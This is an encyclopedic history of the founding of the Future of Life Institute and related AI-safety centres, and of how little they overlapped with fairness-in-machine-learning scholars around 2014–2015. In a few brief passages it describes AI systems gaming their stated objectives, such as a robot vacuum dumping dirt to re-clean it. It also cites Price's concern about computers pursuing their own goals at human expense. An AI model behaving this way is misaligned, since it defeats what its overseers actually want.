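# The Founding of the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Their Contacts with Fairness Scholars

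## The two research communities before the new institutions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) are organisations that study artificial intelligence (AI) or fund research on it. FLI is a non-profit that began in Boston in 2014. CFI is part of the University of Cambridge and CHAI is part of the University of California, Berkeley. Both opened in 2016. Much of the three organisations' work concerns AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm that their makers did not intend.

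In the same years, another group of researchers studied systems already in use, such as programs that score loan applicants or direct police patrols. These fairness and accountability scholars (fairness scholars, for short) study discrimination, opacity and responsibility in automated decisions. Most of those in this history organised, spoke or published at a workshop series called FAT/ML or at the conference that followed it. Participant lists, grant records and joint papers show roughly how much contact the three institutions had with them. Both groups existed before the institutions opened, and the safety group is older.

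### The existential-risk organisations

AI safety developed within a slightly wider subject, existential risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of a Cambridge centre on the subject, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the term covers any threat, such as an asteroid strike, that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". The second half of the definition includes disasters that people survive but never recover from. By 2014 three small organisations were working on such risks, with AI among their main concerns.

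The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses funded it, and its original aim was to speed up AI development. It turned towards AI's dangers in 2005, according to doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until it took its present name in 2013. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its mission as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems",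 which in practice meant mathematics done outside any university. MIRI has since lost confidence in that programme. In its own account, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, it now calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves the problem.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a writer on information technology. According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, and a small portion of it went to FHI. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI, wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he admits is not unbiased. He writes that FHI started with only three salaried researchers besides the director. The European Union funded its first major project, which dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. Staff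 sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money.

AI was one subject among several at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke. It became central around 2011, partly by accident. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Demis Hassabis, of the newly founded company DeepMind, presented at an FHI conference in January 2011, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who later founded CHAI, gave the keynote at another in September 2013. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says the School's direct funding ended in 2012. Other donors replaced it, including the insurer Amlin, which wanted research on the risks of relying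 on models. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024.

The third organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. The philosopher Huw Price, who tells the story in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), shared the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die from an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to become a professor at Cambridge, where he introduced Tallinn to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had written on catastrophic risk. In November 2012 the three proposed CSER, to cover dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI.

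The University of Cambridge announcement named no funder, but it gave a reason for involving a university. Price conceded that some of these ideas sounded like science fiction, but argued that this was a danger if it kept serious researchers away. Cambridge could lend the subject "academic respectability". The argument mattered later because CFI grew out of CSER.

Many of the people and donors around these organisations also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The tie was especially close at Oxford. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement's case for working on extinction risk is that, if future people count, even a small reduction in the risk protects an enormous number of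 lives. If hardly anyone is working on the problem, extra money or time should also achieve more there than in a crowded field. Many people dispute this argument, either over how much weight future people deserve or over whether anyone knows how to reduce the risk. Sandberg describes FHI choosing its topics by this kind of marginal reasoning. The movement's largest sums came later. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022.

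### The first FAT/ML workshop

Fairness scholars had no comparable institute in 2014. They met for one day in Montreal, on Friday 12 December, at the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). It ran alongside seventeen others at NIPS, a leading annual conference on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs work out rules from past examples). Moritz Hardt of IBM Research and Solon Barocas of Princeton University organised it. In their entry in the NIPS (2014) workshop book, they raised concerns about decisions in policing, employment, health, education and commerce.

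The entry also links the workshop to the White House. In January 2014, in a speech about reforming American signals intelligence, President Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of "big data". The review team held conferences with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, New York University and Berkeley, and published its report in May. The review had started with surveillance, but the report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), raised a civil rights concern, warning of "encoding discrimination in automated decisions". American law keeps race, gender and religion out of credit scores and lets people see and correct their files, but companies had begun to sell other scores, nominally for marketing. *Big Data* pointed out that these could affect someone's chances of finding a home or keeping a job without those protections. EPIC's *White House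 Publishes Report on "Big Data and Future of Privacy"* (2014) lists six recommendations from the review, the fifth of which was to expand technical expertise to stop discrimination.

In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, their workshop abstract, Hardt and Barocas wrote, "Our workshop takes up this call." They asked participants mostly technical questions, such as whether a program can stay accurate once its designers remove discriminatory bias, whether people can interpret it, and whether an outsider can test its compliance with a policy.

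The data scientist Cathy O'Neil sat on the closing panel and wrote up the day on the blog mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Cancelled flights cost O'Neil the first two talks, so the account is incomplete, but it gives a good sense of the range:

- Michael Tschantz presented an experiment with Anupam Datta in which fresh browsers posed as men and women who differed in nothing else. Google showed the "men" far more advertisements promising jobs above $200,000. The advertisements were really for career coaching, and the experiment could not settle whether Google or the advertiser was responsible.
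- Sorelle Friedler, working with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, proposed ranking people within their own group and then comparing the ranks. O'Neil recognised this as affirmative action and approved.
- Ed Felten and Josh Kroll described encrypted records that could prove an organisation had applied the same rule to everyone, without settling whether the rule itself was fair.
- David Robinson and Harlan Yu worked with civil rights groups in Washington and had contributed to the Podesta review.

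Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued for involving social scientists. In remarks reprinted in The Living Library's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, Wallach said that questions of bias and inclusion might be new to computer scientists, but social scientists had dealt with them for a long time. The panel, which included O'Neil, Rayid Ghani of the University of Chicago and Foster Provost of New York University, argued over whether lenders should publish their credit-scoring models. The organisers had promised speakers from machine learning, data mining, computational social science, information security, policy and law, but not from philosophy, the discipline of Bostrom and Price. O'Neil's report broadly matches that list.

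### A fairness problem and a value alignment problem

Three months before the workshop, Hardt (2014) explained to general readers in *How big data is unfair* why a program that is never given anyone's race can still treat races differently. One of the points concerns averages. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 people apply to a lender for loans and all of them would repay, but the lender's model wrongly refuses 50.

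| Group | Applicants who would repay | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| B | 100 | 23 | 23% |
| Both | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The lender's model is right 95% of the time, but it is almost eight times as likely to turn down a reliable applicant from group B as one from group A. That gap is a fairness problem that the overall accuracy figure does not show.

Hardt gave several reasons why such gaps arise unintentionally. Past decisions may carry old prejudice, which the program then learns. The program also has fewer examples to learn from for a minority. A pattern that holds for the majority may even be misleading for others. For example, a common name suggests a genuine account in one culture, while in another most genuine names are rare. Deleting the "race" column does little, because postcodes, names and purchases together usually reveal a person's race.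 Stating fairness as a formula is harder, and researchers soon found several formulas to choose from. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork was already defending one approach in a September 2014 lecture at the Warren Center (2014), in which a classification is fair only when it treats similar individuals similarly. The difficulty with this approach is deciding who counts as similar.

Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want, even when they have not stated it fully. Suppose a hospital with one doctor on duty uses a scheduling program to minimise the average wait. Six patients arrive together. Five have minor injuries that take ten minutes each to treat, and one has a heart attack that takes an hour. If the doctor treats the heart attack first, the average wait is about 67 minutes. If the doctor treats it last, the average is 25 minutes. The program therefore puts the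 heart attack patient last, which meets the hospital's stated goal but leaves the most urgent case waiting 50 minutes.

The existential-risk organisations worried about systems too capable for anyone to overrule. In the Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), Price said the threat comes when computers start directing resources towards their own goals at the expense of human concerns. Price liked to compare this to the situation of gorillas, which are dying out because people have reshaped their habitat for other purposes, not because people are hostile to them.

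The lender and the hospital each use a program that does well on the number its designers chose but badly on something people care about. The two communities differed mostly in which cases they thought urgent. Tschantz and Datta could count advertisements from a system that millions of people already used, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky had to reason about machines that nobody had built, where the stakes might be far higher but the evidence was thinner. The similarity between their problems gave the two groups a possible subject for discussion.

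### Five kinds of engagement

"Engagement" can mean anything from a polite sentence to years of joint work, so it helps to separate the five kinds of contact that leave a record.

| Kind of contact | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mention in an agenda | The writers knew of the subject and thought it relevant | Whether anyone went on to work on it |
| A seat at an event | A fairness scholar attended or spoke | Whether anyone listened, or stayed in touch |
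| A grant | An institution spent money on the work | Whether its own staff took any part |
| A post or affiliation | An institution gave a scholar a formal standing | Whether the post involved pay, time or influence |
| Joint research | People from both sides agreed on a text and signed it | Whether colleagues shared the interest |

The order runs roughly from weak evidence to strong. A shared paper is stronger evidence than a shared panel because it usually takes months and its authors have to agree on what they believe, whereas panelists spend an hour together and can fail to engage with one another's points. But a large grant that funds three years of research on discrimination may matter more than one name among thirty on a report.

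Two cautions apply to all five. An institution can fund research on biased algorithms without ever dealing with anyone from FAT/ML, so contact with the subject does not establish contact with its specialists. A name's absence from an incomplete list also proves little. No founder or researcher of MIRI, FHI or CSER appears in O'Neil's account of Montreal, which is consistent with two separate communities, but O'Neil missed two talks and had no reason to list the audience. The guest list for FLI's first conference, which opened in Puerto Rico three weeks later, is a better source.

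## The Future of Life Institute and its Puerto Rico conference, 2014 to January 2015

### The founders

Five people founded FLI, and none of them did AI research as a main job. Max Tegmark, who led the group, was a cosmologist and physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Anthony Aguirre was a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Viktoriya Krakovna was writing a doctorate in statistics at Harvard, and Meia Chita-Tegmark studied how children develop language at a Boston University autism centre. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, had co-founded CSER and was giving money to FHI and MIRI. Most of these details come from the biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015), the participant list for its first conference.

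Several of the five already knew one another. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark were married, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. Tegmark and Aguirre had co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research in physics and cosmology. Tegmark was also connected to Tallinn through CSER. Moss (2014), in a Cambridge notice from early May, lists Tegmark on CSER's advisory board, along with Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell. It is less clear how Krakovna joined the group. One possible link is Boston's small circle of people who followed MIRI's work. János Kramár, who had a master's degree in statistics from Harvard and became one of FLI's first organisers, ran two MIRI-style workshops in the city in 2014.

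Sources disagree about when the five founded FLI. Wikipedia gives March 2014, while the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives May. The group most likely formed in March and went public in May. It certainly existed before its launch on 24 May. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek had already listed it with CSER, FHI and MIRI as one of the few institutes doing serious work on AI's risks, in an article calling for more research. Moss reported their call on 6 May.

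The launch was a public panel discussion in an MIT lecture hall on a Saturday evening, under the title "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". The actor Alan Alda, who had presented science programmes on television, moderated. As Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, set out the programme, each of the five panellists had a subject:

- George Church, a Harvard geneticist, spoke about synthetic biology.
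- Ting Wu, also a Harvard geneticist, spoke about personal genetics.
- Andrew McAfee of MIT spoke about the wealth that new technology creates and how unequally people share it.
- Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, took near-term AI and autonomous weapons.
- Tallinn took long-term AI and the "singularity", the idea that machines might one day outstrip human intelligence so far that nobody can predict what follows.

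AI was therefore only one of the institute's subjects at first. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes FLI's stated mission, which was to support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". McAfee's topic came closest to the interests of fairness scholars, but it was income inequality rather than discrimination by machines.

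### An institute run by volunteers

FLI's scientific advisory board attracted more attention than its founders did. An advance notice of the launch from the Future of Humanity Institute already described Church, Alda and Wilczek as board members. By January 2015 the press was naming others, and FLI's own annual report for that year adds the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Together the sources give these names:

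| Field | Advisers |
|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek, Martin Rees, Saul Perlmutter |
| Computer science | Stuart Russell |
| Biology | George Church |
| Philosophy | Nick Bostrom |
| Economics | Erik Brynjolfsson |
| Business | Elon Musk |
| Acting and science communication | Alan Alda, Morgan Freeman |

The list is probably incomplete, and the date when each person joined is uncertain. Perlmutter, for instance, appears in Wikipedia's account of the board in 2017, when it had fourteen members. Still, physicists clearly outnumbered computer scientists, which is unsurprising for a board that two cosmologists helped put together. Several advisers also advised or had founded one of the older existential-risk organisations. None of the eleven specialised in discrimination or the law of automated decisions.

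Volunteers did the day-to-day work. Krakovna coordinated them at first, according to Politjobs' *Future of Life (FLI)*, which reproduces the institute's description of itself. The volunteers met in the Boston area to think up projects, then split into smaller groups to carry them out. The institute concentrated on publicity and bringing researchers together, and left most of the research to FHI, CSER and MIRI.

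*Making a Difference* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's annual report, shows how cheaply FLI operated. The board took no pay and FLI spent nothing on fundraising. Richard Mallah, one of the most active volunteers, had a full-time job leading AI research at the software company Cambridge Semantics, but still went to nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops in 2015. Kramár had worked in algorithmic trading before joining FLI as a researcher and event organiser. The other core team members and volunteers listed in the report were James Babcock, Riley Carney, Ariel Conn, Ales Flidr, Jesse Galef, Eric Gastfriend, Peter Haas, Max Kesin, Daniel Miller, Chase Moores, Lucas Perry and David Stanley. Some of them may have joined after the first conference.

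Tallinn and Matt Wage, an individual donor, provided the seed money in 2014. In *Making a Difference*, FLI also thanks Nisan Stiennon, Jacob Trefethen and the writer Sam Harris for helping pay for its early work. Because these supporters were private individuals rather than foundations or government agencies, FLI could plan a conference within months of its launch without writing a grant application.

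### The conference in Puerto Rico

FLI held the conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it. The event page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), also credits FLI and CSER with support, but the annual report describes Tallinn as the only funder, so their help was probably practical. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, with 5% going to conferences and most of that to this one, so the conference cost no more than about $145,000, unless FLI paid some of the bills in 2014.

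Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee came from AI, including Russell, Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova, Bart Selman of Cornell, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman). The other two were Tegmark and Brynjolfsson. This was a remarkable committee for an institute less than a year old with no AI professor among its founders. Senior people in the field were now inviting their colleagues to discuss AI's dangers, and those colleagues might have ignored an invitation that came only from philosophers and physicists.

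The organisers kept journalists out and applied a version of the Chatham House rule that barred anyone from sharing a participant's talk or remarks without permission. They wanted people to speak candidly, and company researchers in particular had reasons to be careful in public. The programme and some of the slides are public, but the panel discussions are not, so the arguments made there are hard to reconstruct.

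After a Saturday morning of overview talks, the programme had four sessions of about three hours each. On both days, participants had more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and small-group discussion on the beach.

| Session | Main question | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday afternoon | How can society gain from AI without damaging the labour market? | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
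| Sunday morning | How and when might people create human-level AI? | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| Sunday afternoon | Is an "intelligence explosion" science or fiction? | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Monday morning | How should the law treat autonomous systems? | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff, David Vladeck |

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and so soon far surpasses human abilities. MIRI and FHI had been discussing the idea for years, mostly among themselves. In San Juan, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI sat on a panel about it with Legg and with Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London.

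Fairness would have fit most naturally into Monday's session on law and ethics. The organisers' description of the session starts with self-driving cars. If the cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, they wrote, the makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than 16,000 thank-you notes. They also asked who should be liable when an autonomous system goes wrong, how to deal with criminal uses of AI, and what rules should apply to military and financial systems. They did not ask whether a system might treat some groups of people worse than others, which the FAT/ML workshop in Montreal had focused on three weeks earlier. Speakers may have raised it anyway, since a discussion of financial systems could easily turn to lending.

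### The participants and the FAT/ML speakers

FLI's annual report lists the number of participants as 79. The caption to the group photograph also names 79 people, but the participant list has only 77 biographies. Seven people in the photograph, including Harris and J.B. Straubel of Tesla, have no biography, and five people with biographies are missing from the photograph. The caption and the participant list together give 84 names, though a few of the five may have cancelled.

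Seventy-seven of these people can be sorted by field from their biographies. The numbers are approximate because some people would fit in two rows. Most of MIRI's staff are counted under AI, for example, although few computer science departments in 2015 would have considered MIRI's research part of their subject.

| Main field | People | Including |
|---|---|---|
| AI, computing and statistics | 39 | Russell, Hassabis, Yudkowsky |
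| Philosophy and ethics | 8 | Bostrom, Price, Roff |
| Economics and business research | 5 | Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Manyika |
| Psychology and brain science | 5 | Greene, Chita-Tegmark |
| Law and public policy | 4 | Vladeck |
| Physics | 3 | Tegmark, Aguirre |
| Business, investment and other work | 13 | Musk, Tallinn |

The largest group, 35 people, worked at universities. Google employed eleven, four of them at DeepMind, which it had bought a year earlier. Fourteen worked for other companies, for investment firms or for themselves, and four worked for other institutes and non-profits. The remaining thirteen worked for existential-risk organisations: six for FHI, five for MIRI, and one each for CSER and FLI.

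That last figure understates how many guests came from the existential-risk network. Huw Price counts as a Cambridge professor although he co-founded CSER, and four of FLI's five founders count as academics. Michael Vassar ran a medical research company that Tallinn had co-founded, but he had earlier been executive director of MIRI under its old name. Adding these six people, along with Tallinn, Mallah and the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, brings the total to 22, more than a quarter of the list. The conference was partly a meeting between this network and mainstream AI researchers, with economists and lawyers as a third group.

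One can check the conference's 84 names against the FAT/ML organisers and speakers in Cathy O'Neil's account on mathbabe. Her account lists fifteen people: the two organisers, ten speakers and co-authors, and the three members of the closing panel, including O'Neil.

None of the fifteen appears on the Puerto Rico list or in the photograph. The closest match is a surname, shared by Hanna Wallach, who spoke in Montreal, and the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, who was in San Juan. Hardt worked for IBM and Hanna Wallach for Microsoft, and no biography on the list gives either company as a current employer.

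The overlap of zero is weak evidence of a divide between the two groups. Only fifteen people are counted for FAT/ML, including co-authors who may not have travelled to Montreal. If FLI had drawn its 84 guests at random from 5,000 people with a professional interest in AI, including all fifteen, it would have picked an average of about 0.25 people from FAT/ML (84 × 15 ÷ 5,000), and about three times in four it would have picked nobody. FAT/ML was also new, and FLI probably sent most of its invitations before the workshop took place. There is no public record of who declined one.

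The comparison also misses any contact that neither list records. The speakers O'Neil missed could include someone who went on to San Juan. At least one Puerto Rico participant could have dropped in, since Laurent Orseau of DeepMind helped organise another workshop on the same floor of the same building that day, according to NIPS. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who has a biography on FLI's list, spoke at the main conference that week (NIPS, 2014). Neither fact suggests any interest in fairness, but the two groups' professional circles overlapped.

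FLI chose its guests deliberately, so its choice of legal and ethical experts is better evidence than the count. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who gave the overview talk on law, worked on robots, drones, driverless cars and privacy. Roff studied autonomous weapons, and Greene studied the psychology of moral judgement. James Moor of Dartmouth had helped to found computer ethics in the 1980s. David Vladeck was probably closest to the fairness scholars. He had spent nearly four years directing consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that pursues companies for unfair and deceptive practices, before returning to teach law at Georgetown. So the organisers wanted people who knew about privacy and harm to consumers, but they seem to have looked among experts on robots, weapons and regulation rather than among the computer scientists who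 were trying to measure discrimination.

### The letter, the research priorities and the pledge

FLI claimed three main results for the conference: an open letter, a research priorities document and a $10 million donation from Musk.

The letter was short and mild. Its signatories argued that AI was making steady progress and would increasingly affect society, so researchers should work on making it beneficial as well as capable. Newspapers picked up the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is close to a definition of value alignment. The letter also presented the work as a continuation of a respectable 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had set up and Horvitz and Selman had co-chaired.

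More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Horvitz, Norvig and the association's president, Tom Dietterich, alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A day later The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) counted more than 150 names, and by the end of the year there were over 8,600. The letter's mildness probably helped, because someone who thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense could still sign a call for reliable software. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of what anyone believed about existential risk.

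Some journalists made the letter sound more frightening than it was. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter and the attached document "remarkably even-handed" and attacked CNET and the BBC for their headlines.

The research priorities document mattered more in practice, because FLI based its grant programme on it. The document gave examples of research the signatories wanted, which CSER described as covering law, ethics and economics, as well as computer science research on AI that is robust and "aligned with human interests". In the letter, the signatories called such research necessarily interdisciplinary and listed philosophy, computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as intended) among the subjects it would need. Fairness research could have fit under several of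 these headings. Law and ethics include discrimination and privacy, and Hardt and Barocas had asked in Montreal how to test whether a program complies with a policy, which is close to asking whether it does what people want. But neither discrimination nor privacy appears in the letter, and headings as broad as "law" and "ethics" do not show how much weight the drafters gave to these two topics.

Musk had spoken in San Juan and sat on FLI's advisory board. FLI announced his $10 million donation on 15 January, ten days after the conference ended. It was a very large sum for the field. In August 2015 the charity evaluator GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each (*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*), so the donation equalled roughly five years of their combined spending. Musk gave the money for FLI to pass on to other researchers, so its volunteers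 had to decide what AI safety research should be. They invited applications on 22 January.

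## The first grants for AI safety research, 2015

### The call for proposals

FLI offered about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in its January call and kept the rest for later rounds. Researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions could apply. Under the rules in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a small team could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, and a larger group could ask for $500,000 to $2 million to set up a centre on AI policy. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics together, and 15% on education, but planned to adjust these shares based on the applications.

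FLI's suggested topics included who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, whether governments should ban some autonomous weapons, and how a society with few jobs could flourish. Applicants could also study how to protect privacy as AI gets better at interpreting emails, phone calls and shopping habits. Discrimination was not among the examples, though FLI did not present them as a complete list.

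Two conditions probably discouraged fairness scholars more than the missing example did. FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities", though work on present-day problems qualified if it was likely to be a first step towards long-term solutions. FLI also wanted to fund work that other funders neglected, so it warned that projects well suited to a National Science Foundation grant would generally be poor candidates for its own. Someone who studied biased credit scores could have argued that the work met both conditions, but would have had to do so in 500 words.

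Two longer documents accompanied the call. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) warned that automation might widen income gaps, and that these could "fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender", and they invited research on the effects. This is the closest they came to the fairness scholars' subject, but it concerns who loses income to machines, whereas the Montreal workshop had dealt with the decisions machines make about people. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* repeats the passage and mentions fairness only as an example of an ethical value, along with compassion, generosity and mercy.

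Both documents nevertheless had a heading, "validity", that would have suited fairness research. It covered systems that meet their formal requirements and still behave badly. The example was a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The made-up lender described earlier has a validity problem in this sense, because its model is accurate overall but much harsher on one group.

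FLI asked people to forward the call. Bill Hibbard sent it to an online discussion group on 6 February in *Request for proposals* (2015). The version he sent suggested work on making machine learning "more interpretable", which Hardt and Barocas had also asked about in Montreal. Five days later, Katja Grace offered project ideas to potential applicants in *Multipolar research questions* (2015). Both already had ties to FLI, since Hibbard had commented on the research priorities and Grace on the longer survey. We can't tell from these two messages who else heard about the grants.

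### Two rounds of review

Applicants had 38 days, until 1 March, to send in a short summary, a rough budget and a CV. About 300 applied. At the end of March, the Future of Life Institute (2015) put the total they requested at about $100 million. Its annual report gives $105 million, an average of $350,000 each. Expert reviewers chose roughly the strongest quarter, or about 75 applicants, to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Other experts then assessed the proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to decide on the grants. The annual report puts the number of reviewers at 16 but does not name them.

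Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winning teams in *And the winners are…* on 1 July. They made up about one in eight applicants and about half of the finalists.

Musk's donation made the choice harder because it required FLI to spend the $6 million over three years, at $2 million a year. Twenty one-year projects at $100,000 each would have used up the first year's money and left FLI with $4 million that none of them could spend. The panel therefore needed either longer projects or a second donor whose money was more flexible.

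### Open Philanthropy's part

The second donor was Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority in March 2015. It regarded the round as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and wanted good applicants to feel that applying had been worth their time. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, reviewed the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

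Amodei also joined FLI's review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and ten did, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff believed, but were not certain, that these proposals would not have advanced without his support. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either unsuccessful or withdrawn.

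Lempel and Amodei found more good proposals than $6 million would cover. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and at the June meeting it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before the money was added. The addition comes to about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the average project grant in the round. Lempel also helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, in some cases spreading the costs over three years to meet Musk's condition.

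Between eight and twelve of the winners therefore probably owed their grants to Open Philanthropy, depending on how many of Amodei's four were also among the eight. Open Philanthropy had this much influence even though it supplied only about a sixth of the money. Its staff welcomed variety, but they wanted to build up research on advanced AI, so they had no particular reason to look for proposals on discrimination.

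Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but found parts of the process frustrating. Its staff had expected more very strong proposals than they found, based on an early estimate from FLI. Some applicants had not known what kinds of research were eligible. Others were unsure whether to ask their universities to accept FLI's 15% limit on overheads (the share of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs). FLI also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although the call for proposals had given that figure as the approximate minimum. Ten of the 32 project grants were below it. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, perhaps because the grants had become too small to be worth the work. Few of the winning projects were on deep learning, then the fastest-moving part of AI.

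### Where the money went

The amounts below come from the list of awards in FLI's annual report. FLI did not divide the 32 research projects by subject, so the grouping into three project rows is approximate and based on the published summaries.

| Type of award | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Projects in computer science, including machine ethics | 23 | $3,806,883 | 57% |
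| Projects in law, ethics, economics and finance | 5 | $655,210 | 10% |
| Projects in forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

The centre grant went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre that would work out policies for AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields. The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell for research on value alignment, and the smallest, $20,000, went to Kaj Sotala for a study of whether machines could learn moral concepts as people do. (Several winners, Russell among them, soon had posts at CHAI or CFI.)

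Wendell Wallach received $180,000 for three workshops on autonomous machines. Anna Salamon received $111,757 to train 45 AI students in reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer programme for gifted school pupils, and Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on the future of work. FLI gave less than it had planned to education and to law, ethics and economics, and put the difference into computer science and policy.

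FLI has given several totals for the round and has not explained the differences. In July 2015 it announced about $7 million. Its annual report gives both $7 million and $7.1 million, and its page on the programme gives $6.5 million. The listed awards add up to $6.70 million. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 make just under $7.2 million, so the higher figures probably describe the money available. The $6.5 million could be what FLI eventually paid out, because it paid for multi-year projects one year at a time and could stop paying if a project went badly.

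Some winners had helped to define the subject. Of the 22 people named in the research priorities document as having drafted it or commented on it, six won grants: Russell, Tom Dietterich, David Parkes, Heather Roff, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman. Together they received about $1.18 million, or 18% of the total. Two more winners, Grace and Owain Evans, had commented on the longer survey. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since a new field has few experts and FLI would be likely to ask them for advice. But these people knew what FLI wanted when other applicants were unsure what was eligible. None of the fifteen people in O'Neil's account of the Montreal workshop is among the 22.

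### Fairness in the 37 projects

None of the 37 projects set out to study discrimination or fairness between groups, judging by the summaries and technical abstracts that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the summaries under the winners' names. "Discrimination" appears in none of these texts, and "race" appears only in "the human race".

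"Bias" occurs several times, meaning error in human reasoning. Salamon wanted to teach AI students to overcome biases that might distort their judgment about AI's risks, and Steinhardt's summer programme included "cognitive debiasing". Evans's project was about inferring what people want from their behaviour, so it had to allow for impulsiveness and procrastination. Someone who keeps putting off a medical check-up may still want to be healthy, but a program that assumed people always act on their preferences would conclude otherwise.

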